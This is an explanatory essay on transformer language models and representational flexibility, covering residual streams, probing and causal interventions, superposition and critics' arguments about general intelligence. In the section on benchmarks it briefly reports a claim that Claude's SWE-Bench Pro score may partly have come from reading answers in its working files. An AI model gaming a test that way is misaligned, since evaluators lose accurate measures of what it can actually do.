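# Representational flexibility in transformer language models: switching formalisms, revising concepts and holding structured knowledge

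## How a transformer language model represents things

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind, most of which use a design from 2017 called the transformer. Some critics doubt that this design can lead to general intelligence. One of their arguments is that transformers lack representational flexibility, the ability to choose, switch, revise and create representations to suit a problem. People who are stuck on a problem can change how they represent it, for example by drawing a diagram or turning a word puzzle into equations. The critics argue that a transformer cannot do this because it puts everything into a single space of vectors (lists of numbers) and keeps what it has learned in numerical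 weights that stay fixed after training.

Both parts of the complaint loosely describe real features of a transformer. These features are easier to understand by following a sentence through the model.

### One sentence, layer by layer

Suppose a model has to continue "They fished from the river bank". A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units of the model's fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several. For example, the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B splits "corkscrew" into "c", "orks" and "crew", according to *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), a study that matches brain recordings to the vectors inside that model. For simplicity, we'll treat each of the six words here as one token.

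Each token is then converted to its embedding, a vector looked up in a table with one row per vocabulary item. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still favour for its small size, has a table of 50,257 rows, and Google's Gemma 2 2B has one of 256,000, according to *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026). The lookup does not depend on the surrounding text, so "bank" gets the same row in a novel about rivers and in a mortgage contract.

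From here on, each position in the sentence has a running vector, for which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream. Every layer takes the stream as its input and adds its result back in. A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network (often abbreviated MLP). If h stands for the vectors entering the layer, and one leaves out some rescaling steps, the whole operation is:

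h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, then, the stream is the original embedding plus the sum of everything the layers so far have added.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes three smaller vectors from the stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", a head compares the query at "bank" with the keys of all the tokens up to that point and converts the match scores into proportions that sum to one. It then mixes the value vectors in those proportions and adds the result to the stream at "bank". A head might give most of its weight to "river", which would add the information that water is involved. In the models discussed here, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so "river" cannot draw on "bank".

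The feed-forward network works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector, typically to about four times its width, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original width. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that, roughly, attention routes and combines information across positions, while the feed-forward networks transform it and often retrieve facts.

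After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) points out that this vector is the only state from which the model can produce its next token. Whatever "fished" and "river" contribute to the next word must therefore have reached the position of "bank" by then. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, in which the embedding is turned directly into scores. Because no information moves between positions, the best such a model could do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

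### What "a single embedding space" refers to

Because every layer adds to the same stream, all the vectors in it must have the same number of dimensions. This width is in the hundreds for small models, and Elhage and colleagues put it in the tens of thousands for large ones. The phrase "a single embedding space" is correct in the sense that all positions and layers share this width. Within one model, similar inputs tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of "dog", whose vector is close to those for "pet" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses".

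A word can still have more than one location in the space. In "They borrowed from the central bank", "bank" starts from the same lookup vector as in the earlier sentence, but the two occurrences can then acquire different vectors. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) makes this point with the same pair of phrases, "central bank" and "river bank". Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so each occurrence of "bank" has 33 successive vectors, counting the embedding, and only the first has to be the same in both sentences.

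Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed this process in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. They compared the vectors of one word in two senses, as in "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". The vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved partly back together in the late layers, where the models' next-token predictions differed most. Plain distance between vectors is therefore an unreliable measure of how well a model separates two senses. They also swapped vectors between paired sentences to see whether the predictions changed, but that test deserves less weight because, in a pair such as "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", the clue comes after "bank". A model that uses only the preceding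 words has the same vector at "bank" in both sentences.

Vectors of the same width need not encode information in the same way. Researchers sometimes apply the output matrix to a vector from a middle layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Barez and colleagues warn that this assumes the middle layers use the same format as the last layer, which they may not. A wide vector can also hold several kinds of information at once, each in its own subspace, meaning a set of directions within the larger space. Elhage and colleagues note that single attention heads often work with only 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to subspaces that do not overlap, and what a head has written stays there unless a later layer removes it. They avoid calling the stream an "embedding" partly because the stream at one token often holds information about other tokens. Whether one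 such space is enough for general intelligence is a separate question.

### Weights, activations and context

Information can sit in three places in such a system, and they differ in whether they can change while the model is answering.

The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in the embedding table and in the matrices of every layer. GPT-2 Small has 117 million of them, and the largest model that Scott and colleagues studied has 32 billion. Training sets the weights in stages, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The first stage, often on trillions of words, adjusts the weights little by little so that the model predicts the next token better. Later stages use example conversations and human rankings of responses. The weights don't change after training. If a model outputs the fact that the Danube flows through Vienna when its input mentions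 neither the river nor the city, the fact came from the weights.

Activations, which include the residual stream, are the vectors that the model computes anew for each input. They represent what a word means in context, such as "bank" meaning a river bank. Because attention runs only backwards, later text cannot change the vectors already computed at a position. If a story begins "They met at the bank" and continues "and pushed the canoe into the water", the vectors at "bank" do not change, and any correction must happen at later positions.

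The context is the text available to the model, including what it has written so far. It grows by one token at a time as the model answers. During an answer, the model can therefore take in something new only by computing new activations or adding to the text.

In-context learning is when a model temporarily picks up a pattern or task from its context, with no change to its weights. Elhage and colleagues worked out one mechanism behind it in very small transformers that had only attention layers. Suppose the made-up name "Zorblat", split into "Zor" and "blat", appears early in a text, and "Zor" later appears again. A head in an earlier layer has already added information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "blat" carries information about "Zor". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, matches the current "Zor" to that information, attends to "blat" and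 raises its score. The mechanism takes two steps, and induction heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers. It works even for a name that never occurred in training. How far in-context learning extends beyond copying, for example to new meanings for old words, has to be tested by experiment.

One pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations the model can perform in sequence before producing a token. Millière and Buckner mention proofs from complexity theory that transformers cannot solve certain problems without a change to the architecture or to how the model produces its answer. Writing out intermediate steps is a change of the second kind. Each token the model writes is added to the context, where the next pass can use it. A reasoning model is trained to do this at length before it answers. The steps can be in English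 or in a formalism, which is a notation with its own rules of manipulation, such as algebra or a programming language.

### Probes and interventions

Nobody can tell what a vector of a few thousand numbers represents just by looking at it. Calling a vector a representation of something means claiming that it carries information about that thing and that the system uses it as a source of that information. Millière and Buckner treat these as an information condition and a use condition, and illustrate the tests for each with grammatical number. For example, a model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

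Researchers test the information condition with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. For example, they collect vectors from sentences with singular or plural subjects, train the probe to predict which kind each vector came from using some of them, and test it on the rest. A linear probe computes only Wh + b, where h is the vector and W and b are learned numbers. Barez and colleagues recommend keeping probes about this simple, because a powerful probe may work out the answer itself from incidental patterns in the vectors. They also recommend training a control probe on random labels, because if it does nearly as well, the original probe's accuracy shows little about the model.

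High accuracy satisfies the information condition and leaves the use condition open. For that, researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change to activations or weights that they make in order to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. One kind removes information. If w is the direction that the probe relies on, the operation

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

deletes the part of the vector lying along w and keeps the rest. If the model now gets its verbs wrong, it was using what the researchers removed. Another kind, activation patching, transplants part of a vector from a plural sentence into the run on a singular one and checks whether the verb changes to match.

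Millière and Buckner add that a representation must be capable of being wrong, a requirement these tests do not cover. There must therefore be a standard of correctness, which they look for in what training selected the state to do. Once a theory supplies that standard, errors can serve as evidence. Suppose the model wrongly produces a plural verb and the probe decodes "plural" from its activations. If shifting the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, that is evidence, though not conclusive, that the model had misrepresented the subject.

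### Decodable information and used information

Bracket matching shows that probes can read information from a model that the model does not rely on for its task. In the string ([{}]) each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open, and the number of open brackets, the depth, runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny transformers, with two layers and one head each, on strings with 20 or more types of bracket. Probes could read depth from the residual stream, but deleting the depth directions did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket back to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link.

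An investigator with only the probe would have concluded that the model solves the task by counting depth. However, a model can use information that it does not need. Further interventions by Sharma and colleagues suggested that the decoded directions do help determine where the model attends. Barez and colleagues point out more generally that unchanged behaviour after a removal does not prove that the model wasn't using the removed information, since it may hold a second copy or have another route to the same answer.

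*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds the same gap in a model of more ordinary size, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It takes a probe that separates true from false statements, breaks the probe's direction into many smaller features, and tests which of them also affect the model's output. The top features for the probe and the top features for the output overlapped by only about 12%. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27% of outputs, while removing the same number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in an image model that counts objects. It found middle-layer vectors that influenced the count although a probe could barely read it from them, and final-layer vectors from which a probe could easily read the count but which had no effect on the answer.

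Information that can be decoded from a model's vectors but plays no part in its response may be called an inert representation. Such representations matter to the dispute about flexibility because a model might form a new arrangement of vectors in response to its context and then not use it.

### Three questions

The critics' claim involves three questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether a transformer language model can switch formalisms, moving from prose to algebra or code when that makes a problem easier. The second is whether it can revise its concepts, either within one context, where only activations and text can carry the change, or lastingly, once its weights are fixed. The third is whether it holds its knowledge in a structured form that can be inspected, with parts that an investigator or the model itself could find, check and change one at a time.

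## What representational flexibility is and why general intelligence may need it

A problem may be presented to a solver as a paragraph of text or a diagram. To work on it, the solver has to represent it, and that representation determines which objects, properties and moves the solver considers. Two people can read the same puzzle and represent it so differently that one finds it easy and the other hopeless. Representational flexibility covers four abilities, and a system can have one without the others. Suppose a pupil reads that Ann is twice as old as Ben and that their ages add up to 36.

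- Translating means carrying a problem from one given representation to another. The teacher says "write this as equations", and the pupil writes a = 2b and a + b = 36.
- Choosing means picking a helpful representation from those one already knows. Nobody mentions algebra, and the pupil decides to use it instead of guessing ages.
- Revising means changing the representation one is using, by adding something it left out, dropping something irrelevant or redefining a term. If the next question concerns Ann's age in five years, a pupil who has given that age a new letter may notice that it is simply a + 5 and drop the letter.
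- Creating means devising a representation one did not have before. Whoever first let a letter stand for an unknown number did this.

The abilities get harder in roughly this order, though a simple revision can be easier than a difficult choice. Whether something counts as choosing or creating a representation depends on what the solver has already seen. A child who invents tally marks has created a representation, even though other people used them thousands of years earlier. For a language model, the distinction depends on what its training text contained, which outsiders can rarely check.

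### The mutilated checkerboard

An ordinary checkerboard has 64 squares, 32 of each colour. If each domino covers two neighbouring squares, 32 dominoes can cover the board. Cutting off two diagonally opposite corners leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes cover them?

Most people start by representing the board as a set of squares, each free or covered, and a move as placing a domino on two free neighbouring squares. They place dominoes until no more fit, remove some and try again. Herbert Roitblat, a critic of current AI methods who uses the puzzle as a central example, notes in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) that there are over 12 million ways to cover even the full board. No arrangement covers the mutilated board, but a solver using trial and error can establish this only by trying every possibility. Even then, the solver would not know whether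 a larger board could be covered.

Colouring the squares gives a much shorter proof. We number the rows and columns from 1 to 8 and colour each square by whether its row and column numbers add up to an even or odd sum. Moving to a neighbouring square changes the sum by one, so every domino covers one square of each colour, and 31 dominoes always cover 31 of each. The two missing corners have the sums 1 + 1 = 2 and 8 + 8 = 16, which are both even, so the corners have the same colour. Removing them leaves 30 squares of that colour and 32 of the other, so no arrangement of dominoes can cover the board.

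The argument works for every board size. On an n × n board, the row and column numbers of two opposite corners add up to 2 and 2n. Both sums are even, so the corners have the same colour. If n is even, removing them leaves n²/2 − 2 squares of that colour and n²/2 of the other. If n is odd, removing them leaves an odd number of squares, which dominoes cannot cover anyway.

A similar-looking puzzle has the opposite answer. If one cuts off two corners on the same side of the ordinary board, their sums are 2 and 9, so they differ in colour and 31 squares of each colour remain. Dominoes can cover this board, with three filling the six squares left in the shortened row and four filling each of the other seven rows.

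The puzzle can test different ones of the four abilities, depending on the board and the solver. On a printed board the colours are visible, so a solver who ignored them at first has to revise their representation to include them. On a blank grid, the solver has to come up with the colouring. Someone who has studied tiling problems only needs to choose colouring from the methods they already know, since mathematicians often use colouring arguments.

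### Search, structure and insight

Early AI researchers met the same phenomenon when they wrote programs to solve puzzles. In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, Amarel (1968) reformulates a river-crossing puzzle five times. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two people. Wherever there are missionaries, cannibals must not outnumber them. In his first formal version, Amarel names each person, records where each one is, and treats boarding, rowing and landing as separate steps. He then proves that if both banks are safe before and after a crossing, the boat is safe too, which lets him merge the steps into one.

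Next he drops the names, because safety depends only on numbers. He also drops the right bank, since anyone who is not on the left must be there. What remains is a vector of three numbers:

(M, C, B)

M and C count the missionaries and cannibals on the left bank, and B is 1 if the boat is there and 0 if it isn't. The task is to get from (3, 3, 1) to (0, 0, 0) by subtracting and adding small vectors. If each person is named, there are 2⁷ = 128 ways to place the six people and the boat on the two banks. With three numbers, there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations. Amarel then finds a symmetry. Replacing (M, C, B) with (3 − M, 3 − C, 1 − B), which swaps the banks, and reversing time turns any permitted crossing into another permitted crossing. The same change turns any solution into a valid solution, so a solver can work from both ends at once.

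Amarel made these revisions himself, but he hoped that understanding how formulation affects effort would help people design programs that choose a representation automatically. He ranked representations by how easy they make the puzzle. *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972), a memo from the files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, instead seeks a formulation that can accept the problem with only the information a solver starts with. An input of (3, 3, 1) does not meet that requirement because it already contains part of the solution.

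Herbert Simon, another founder, made the point more generally in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). His criteria for a well-structured problem include a definite test for solutions, a problem space that contains every state and move the solver might consider, and a feasible amount of computation. He argues that even finding proofs in formal logic can fail to meet these criteria, because a person may bring in a truth table or an analogy with another proof. A problem that is unmanageable in its original space may be easy for a solver who can use knowledge from another.

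That sentence could summarize the critics' position, but Simon drew the opposite conclusion about machines. He saw no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and no reason to think that AI would need new kinds of process for ill-structured ones. Programs that used analogies, or reasoned about a logic from outside it, already existed.

*The Mechanism of Restructuring in Geometry* (Ohlsson, 1990) describes what psychologists call restructuring as a change in representation. Psychologists study it with insight problems, in which people typically get stuck and then suddenly see the answer. In a 1990 paper on one such problem, the mutilated checkerboard, Kaplan and Simon compared the solver to someone looking for a diamond in a dark room, who can keep groping or search for the light switch instead. According to *What makes an insight problem?*, Kaplan and Simon explained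 people's performance on the puzzle by the heuristics, or rules of thumb, they use, but accounts of thinking as information processing had otherwise made little progress on insight. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, argued for keeping several representations of the same thing, so that a thinker who gets stuck with one can switch to another.

### Changing what a symbol means

A solver may also have to change what a term means, as mathematicians did when they extended the concept of number to include complex numbers. Santoro, Lampinen and colleagues (2021) give this example in *Symbolic Behaviour in Artificial Intelligence*, a DeepMind paper. They start from the view that a symbol means something only to someone, by convention, and give six criteria for the behaviour of a symbol user who understands this. Such a user takes up existing and new conventions (receptive), creates new ones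 (constructive), treats a symbol's meaning as dependent on the other symbols around it (embedded), can change meanings (malleable), and reasons with meanings and can explain the steps (meaningful). The sixth criterion is that all of these come in degrees (graded).

Malleability matters most for the argument about flexibility, and Santoro and colleagues distinguish two kinds. The first, which they call passive, occurs in any learning system when training on new data changes its grasp of a symbol. In the second, people deliberately change meanings to communicate more easily or to understand something better. Experiments on the second kind must show more than a model following a new definition in its prompt. That shows the model is receptive, but not that it would redefine a term because a problem required it.

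Santoro and colleagues applied the criteria to the language models of 2021 and found the models mostly receptive. Large models could use a made-up verb correctly after reading its definition. With prompting, they had some success at naming what links theoretical particle physics, tennis rackets and sewing, which all involve strings. The team saw no sign that the models would change a meaning to propose a better definition. These findings are five years old, but the team's suggestions for stronger evidence are still useful. One is a model that constructs a new mathematical concept to prove something new.

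### The argument against language models

The critics' case can now take the form of an argument with four premises:

1. General intelligence has to solve some problems that are intractable in the representation in which they arrive.
2. Solving them takes a change of representation.
3. A language model works in one fixed frame.
4. A fixed frame rules out such a change.

If all four premises are true, a language model cannot have general intelligence. Premises 3 and 4 depend on how transformers work, which the next section covers.

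Roitblat's version centres on what he calls anthropogenic debt, meaning a system's dependence on work that people have done for it. He borrows a formula from the machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos:

Learning = Representation + Evaluation + Optimization

According to Roitblat, people supply the representation and the evaluation, and the machine only optimizes its parameters. People decide how to turn words into tokens and vectors, how many layers the network has, what task to train it on and what counts as success. Computers became good at chess only after someone thought of representing play as a tree of moves and countermoves. Roitblat compares crediting the machine with the solution to crediting someone with running a marathon when they drove most of the way and walked the last few feet.

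Roitblat's most detailed case concerns Bongard problems, in which the solver sees two groups of six drawings and has to say what feature all the drawings in one group share and those in the other lack. In 2018 a programmer, Sergii Kharagorgiev, got a neural network to do fairly well on a simplified version. He trained it on a million images built from 24 kinds of shape and replaced the open question with a choice between two pictures. Roitblat concludes that most of the intelligence in the system was Kharagorgiev's. People who write prompts may also supply some of the intelligence credited to a model. In a 2024 study that compared doctors with a language model working alone, the researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's prompt.

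These examples show that people often do the hard part, but Roitblat's general claim goes further. Domingos's formula describes training, and by "representation" he means the formal language in which a learner can express what it learns. Choosing that language does not determine what the learner expresses in it. Researchers needed probes to find out how a tiny transformer matches brackets, which they would not have needed if people had supplied all of its internal representations.

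Simon and Newell had also responded to an earlier form of the marathon comparison, the claim that the real work lies in setting up a problem. They argued that if that were true, someone given a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem, because the set-up would carry over to the rest. Simon still granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring the problem, so Roitblat is right to ask who did the structuring.

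In a later essay, *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, Roitblat compares language models to behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour through links between stimulus and response. He argues that a model stores only how probable each token is in each context. Since only a proposition such as "the sky is purple" can be true or false, and not a single token such as "purple", he concludes that a model of tokens cannot represent truth, let alone the difference between a fact and a supposition. This describes a transformer's output better than its internal computation. For example, the true-or-false direction in Gemma's activations includes some features that affect its answers. Whether such a direction represents truth is open to dispute, but the model computes more than just a probability for each token.

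### Whether general intelligence has to solve such problems

Premise 1 depends on what "general intelligence" means. Roitblat defines it as the ability to solve the full range of problems that people solve. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, defines it as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, given enough time and information. Both definitions cover puzzles such as the checkerboard and everyday cases in which someone has to work out what the problem is before solving it.

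Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would object that critics are looking for a hidden quality that nobody needs. For them, generality is breadth of performance. They define it as a model's expected score over a range of tasks:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[f_M(t)]

Here f_M(t) is model M's score on task t, between 0 and 1, and Q gives the probability that each task comes up. The formula leaves out how the model gets its answers, so on this view a model that does well on enough tasks is general, whether or not it ever changes a representation. They also report that models which do better on ARC-AGI, a set of coloured-grid puzzles meant to test abstract reasoning, do not always do better in LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

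Roitblat replies that a pocket calculator can solve an almost unlimited number of problems, but all of one type. Generality requires solving different types, including problems that have no usable structure at first. Dhar and colleagues could answer that Q should include those types too. But then a system that cannot switch from the representation it is given will score lower on them, and premise 1 follows from their own definition.

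A further problem is that their measure of difficulty depends on a choice of representation that their formula leaves out. Because two models with the same average can fail on very different tasks, they also track how success falls as tasks get harder, and they measure difficulty by the resources a solution takes. But the checkerboard problem takes a vast search in one representation and a count of two colours in another. The objection still shows only that general intelligence need not reach its answers by any particular inner mechanism.

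A more awkward objection is that people rarely restructure problems unaided. In *Insight and search in Katona's five-square problem*, Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich gave 168 people a puzzle about rearranging sticks that form five squares. Some got a hint that narrowed the initial search, and others got one that pointed towards a new representation. Neither hint on its own had much effect on how many people solved the puzzle. In science, as Santoro and colleagues note, only one or a few people may first conceive of an idea such as a sun-centred solar system, and everyone else learns it from them. Most of the representations that an educated adult uses came from other people, so people have a good deal of anthropogenic debt too.

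Critics can answer that premise 1 concerns what a general intelligence can do, even if it rarely does it. Humans produced the colouring argument and the chess tree without help from another species, and Roitblat thinks that ordinary people deal with small ill-structured problems every day. This reply is fair, but it leaves open whose abilities set the standard. Most individuals would fail a standard based on what humanity has achieved over centuries, so failing it would not distinguish a language model from them. If the standard is instead what an ordinary person does, choosing and modest revising should be enough, and a model should be allowed to take hints when people do.

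Bakshi points out that human intelligence is the only example of general intelligence available for study, so it is hard to distinguish what any general intelligence would need from what humans happen to have. One of his 23 proposed requirements is that a system encode the world in terms of concepts and mechanisms instead of surface tokens, but he lists it as a candidate that still needs full examination. Premise 1 is plausible, though it rests more on examples than on an established theory of intelligence.

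### Whether solving them takes a change of representation

A fast enough computer can sometimes do without insight. Roitblat concedes that one could settle the ordinary mutilated board by trying every arrangement. The river crossing is even easier. Amarel found that a program could search all its possibilities without clever rules, while people tended to get stuck at the sixth crossing, where a missionary and a cannibal have to row back to the side they came from. Simon observed that how much computation is practicable depends on the solver's power and patience. Intractability therefore depends partly on the solver, and premise 2 applies to fewer problems as machines get faster.

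The number of possible coverings grows so quickly with the size of the board that trial and error soon becomes hopeless on any machine. A programmer could treat the squares as points in a network and use a standard algorithm to pair them up, but that also changes the representation. If "intractable" means beyond the solver's reach in the given representation, premise 2 is close to true by definition. The exception is a solver who already knows the answer because someone else has changed the representation.

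The kind of process that makes the change is a separate issue, and a more important one for AI. Roitblat holds that no known method can solve insight problems in general, and that a program cannot switch from groping to looking for the light switch unless its designers have built in both strategies. He adds that models can repeat published solutions but could not solve an insight problem whose answer nobody knows. (A later section discusses results on open mathematical problems that bear on this prediction.) Kaplan and Simon, from whom he takes the image, explained the switch by ordinary heuristics. Psychologists haven't settled the matter. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich ask whether insight problems are hard because people need to find the right heuristics or because they need a different representation. Premise 2 is compatible with either answer. Only the stronger claim that no step-by-step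 procedure can change a representation would count against machines as such, and the evidence from people does not establish it.

One could also argue that people have to switch representations but language models don't, because language already suits every subject. Rothschild (2025) makes the best case for this view in *Language and Thought*. He argues that only AI systems trained extensively on language reason well across many domains, and he attributes this to how much detail language leaves out. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 192 bits as text, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. Having fewer details to handle makes it computationally feasible to draw conclusions. Chess notation and number systems are also compact, but unlike language, each serves only one domain.

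Rothschild says his view would be refuted by, for example, a video-prediction system that reasoned well about causes, people and numbers without any training on language. He also concedes that language models have trouble with logic, mathematics and long arguments, where people turn to special formalisms. He was writing about models such as GPT-4, and newer ones have improved a great deal in these areas.

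The critics' best answer is that language is compact because speakers leave out what they consider irrelevant, but someone solving an insight problem doesn't yet know what is relevant. An English description of the checkerboard puzzle can be complete and correct without mentioning that a domino covers one square of each colour, so being able to express the solution in English doesn't mean finding it. Some thinking may also not use language at all. The psychologists Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks quote Einstein's remark that he rarely thought in words, and cite experiments suggesting that people cannot report some of the processes behind insight.

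Still, the colouring argument is easy to express in English, so a solver can replace one description of the board with another without switching languages. Rothschild's argument therefore does little to weaken premise 2, since the solver still has to change the description. It weakens premise 4 more, because English is an example of a single format that allows many different representations of a problem.

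### What success on a benchmark can show

Roitblat raises an objection that applies to any test of these abilities. He holds that success on a benchmark cannot show how a system solved the problems. Concluding that a system is intelligent because it passed a test that an intelligent system would pass is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since the system might have memorized the answers. He describes how a model could pass ARC-AGI without reasoning if people generated the possible grid patterns in advance and labeled each with its rule, so that the model only had to look up the label. In his later essay, he cites a report that some of Claude's success on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, may have come from reading the answers in the files it was working on.

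As a point about deductive logic, this is correct. Scientists, however, seldom deduce causes from effects. They compare how well rival explanations predict what they observe. Let R be the hypothesis that a model changed its representation and M the hypothesis that it remembered the answer. Then, by Bayes' rule,

P(R | success) / P(M | success) = [P(success | R) / P(success | M)] × [P(R) / P(M)]

Memory and insight predict success equally well on the published checkerboard puzzle, so the first ratio on the right is about 1 and success favours neither hypothesis. If two corners on the same side are removed instead, a model that has only stored "mutilated board, impossible" will answer wrongly, while one that counts colours will detect that the old proof no longer applies. Boards of unfamiliar shapes, made up after the model's training ended, distinguish the hypotheses further. If a board is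 very large, the model is unlikely to have tried every arrangement.

Roitblat allows for this when he calls for experiments designed to test whether a competence is general. In his example of the leaked answers, no one could tell from the score alone where the answers came from, but investigators could find evidence of their source. The labelling scheme for ARC-AGI, by contrast, is only a possibility until someone shows that a developer used it. A single score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of representational flexibility, but a pattern of successes and failures on carefully varied problems can be strong evidence, especially if researchers also intervene on the model's activations and see its answers change as predicted.

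## Whether one vector space means one form of representation

The critics' third premise is that a language model works in one fixed frame, which sounds plausible because every state inside a transformer is a vector of the same width. Their fourth is that a fixed frame rules out a change of representation. Whether either premise is true depends on what counts as a frame.

### Medium and format

A computer stores everything as bits. The eight bits 01000001 stand for the number 65 in a program that does arithmetic, the letter A in one that prints text, and a dark grey dot in one that displays pictures. The bits are the medium, and the format is how the system uses them. The format determines which differences between two states matter and which operations make sense, so doubling makes sense for the number 65 but not for the letter A.

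The vectors in a residual stream are a medium in this sense. Each vector in Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, but that doesn't determine how later layers use them. If "one fixed frame" means one medium, premise 3 is true but premise 4 is false, because computers store many formats in a single medium. If it means one format, premise 4 is more plausible, but premise 3 then needs evidence about what the model does with its vectors, because a shared medium doesn't establish a shared format.

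Some critics object to the format of language models' representations. *What's in an embedding?* (2024) grants that the models have a "geometry"-like understanding that suits many applications, but calls it unreliable and weak at inference. The paper proposes adding an "algebraic" representation of knowledge, with symbolic elements taken from expert systems, the rule-based programs of earlier AI. Assessing that claim requires finding out what the geometry inside a model does.

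### How one vector can hold many features

Researchers call a property that a model's vectors encode a feature. In the simplest case, each feature has its own direction v, and the vector h is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength f of its feature:

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

A later layer can read the strength of a feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction. The reading is exact if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but a 4,096-dimensional space has room for only 4,096 such directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store many more features than that by using directions that are nearly at right angles. This works only if few features are active at a time.

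How well it works can be estimated with random directions. Suppose we have one fixed vector and one random vector, both of length 1, and we choose the axes so that the fixed vector lies along the first one. The cosine between the two is then the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and since no coordinate is special, each square is 1/d on average. A typical cosine is therefore

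1/√d = 1/√4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

Now suppose that 50 features are active at strength 1 and a later layer reads some other feature. Each active feature adds an error of about 1/64 to the reading, half of them positive and half negative on average. Because such errors partly cancel, their sum grows with the square root of their number:

√50 × 1/64 ≈ 0.11

An absent feature thus reads as roughly 0.11 or −0.11 instead of 0, which is easy to distinguish from 1. With 1,000 active features, the error would be about 0.49 and readings would become unreliable. Finding enough nearly perpendicular directions is much less of a problem. Among 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, fewer than one pair on average would have a cosine above 0.1 or below −0.1. The directions of real features are not random, though. Related concepts tend to have similar directions and can interfere more than this, while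 training may keep unrelated ones further apart than chance would.

Superposition alone does not answer the critics, because a hundred thousand directions that each record how strongly some property is present would still share a single format. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) extended the superposition hypothesis to features that occupy two or more dimensions. They count such a feature as truly multi-dimensional only if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, like breeds of dog. They consider their evidence for the extended hypothesis preliminary, but some of the features they found could not be represented by a single direction.

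### The days of the week

One of these codes is for the days of the week. Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild each of a model's vectors as a sum of a few directions, and then grouped similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group represented the seven days in calendar order around a circle, and another represented the months in the same way. The circle places Sunday next to Monday, whereas a line would put them at opposite ends.

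A model might not use a circle that appears in a plot of its representations, so Engels and colleagues intervened on it. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". At the word "Monday", they set the position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers almost as much as replacing the entire vector with the one from a question about the other day. GPT-2 had the circles too, but it answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about the same as guessing.

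Whether points between two days on the circle mean anything is a separate question. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found that distances along a curve fitted through a model's vectors match distances between the resulting predictions, which suggests a continuous code. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that this smoothness depends on the layer where one intervenes. The output changed gradually when they moved the vector around the circle near the end of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and then switched quickly to the next, as it would if the circle held seven separate states.

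Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gaps between days on the circle might encode anything. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" shifts the vector slightly towards Sunday, as though the circle recorded the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as clock times did. They then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the vector halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early times, moved the prediction by one to two hours.

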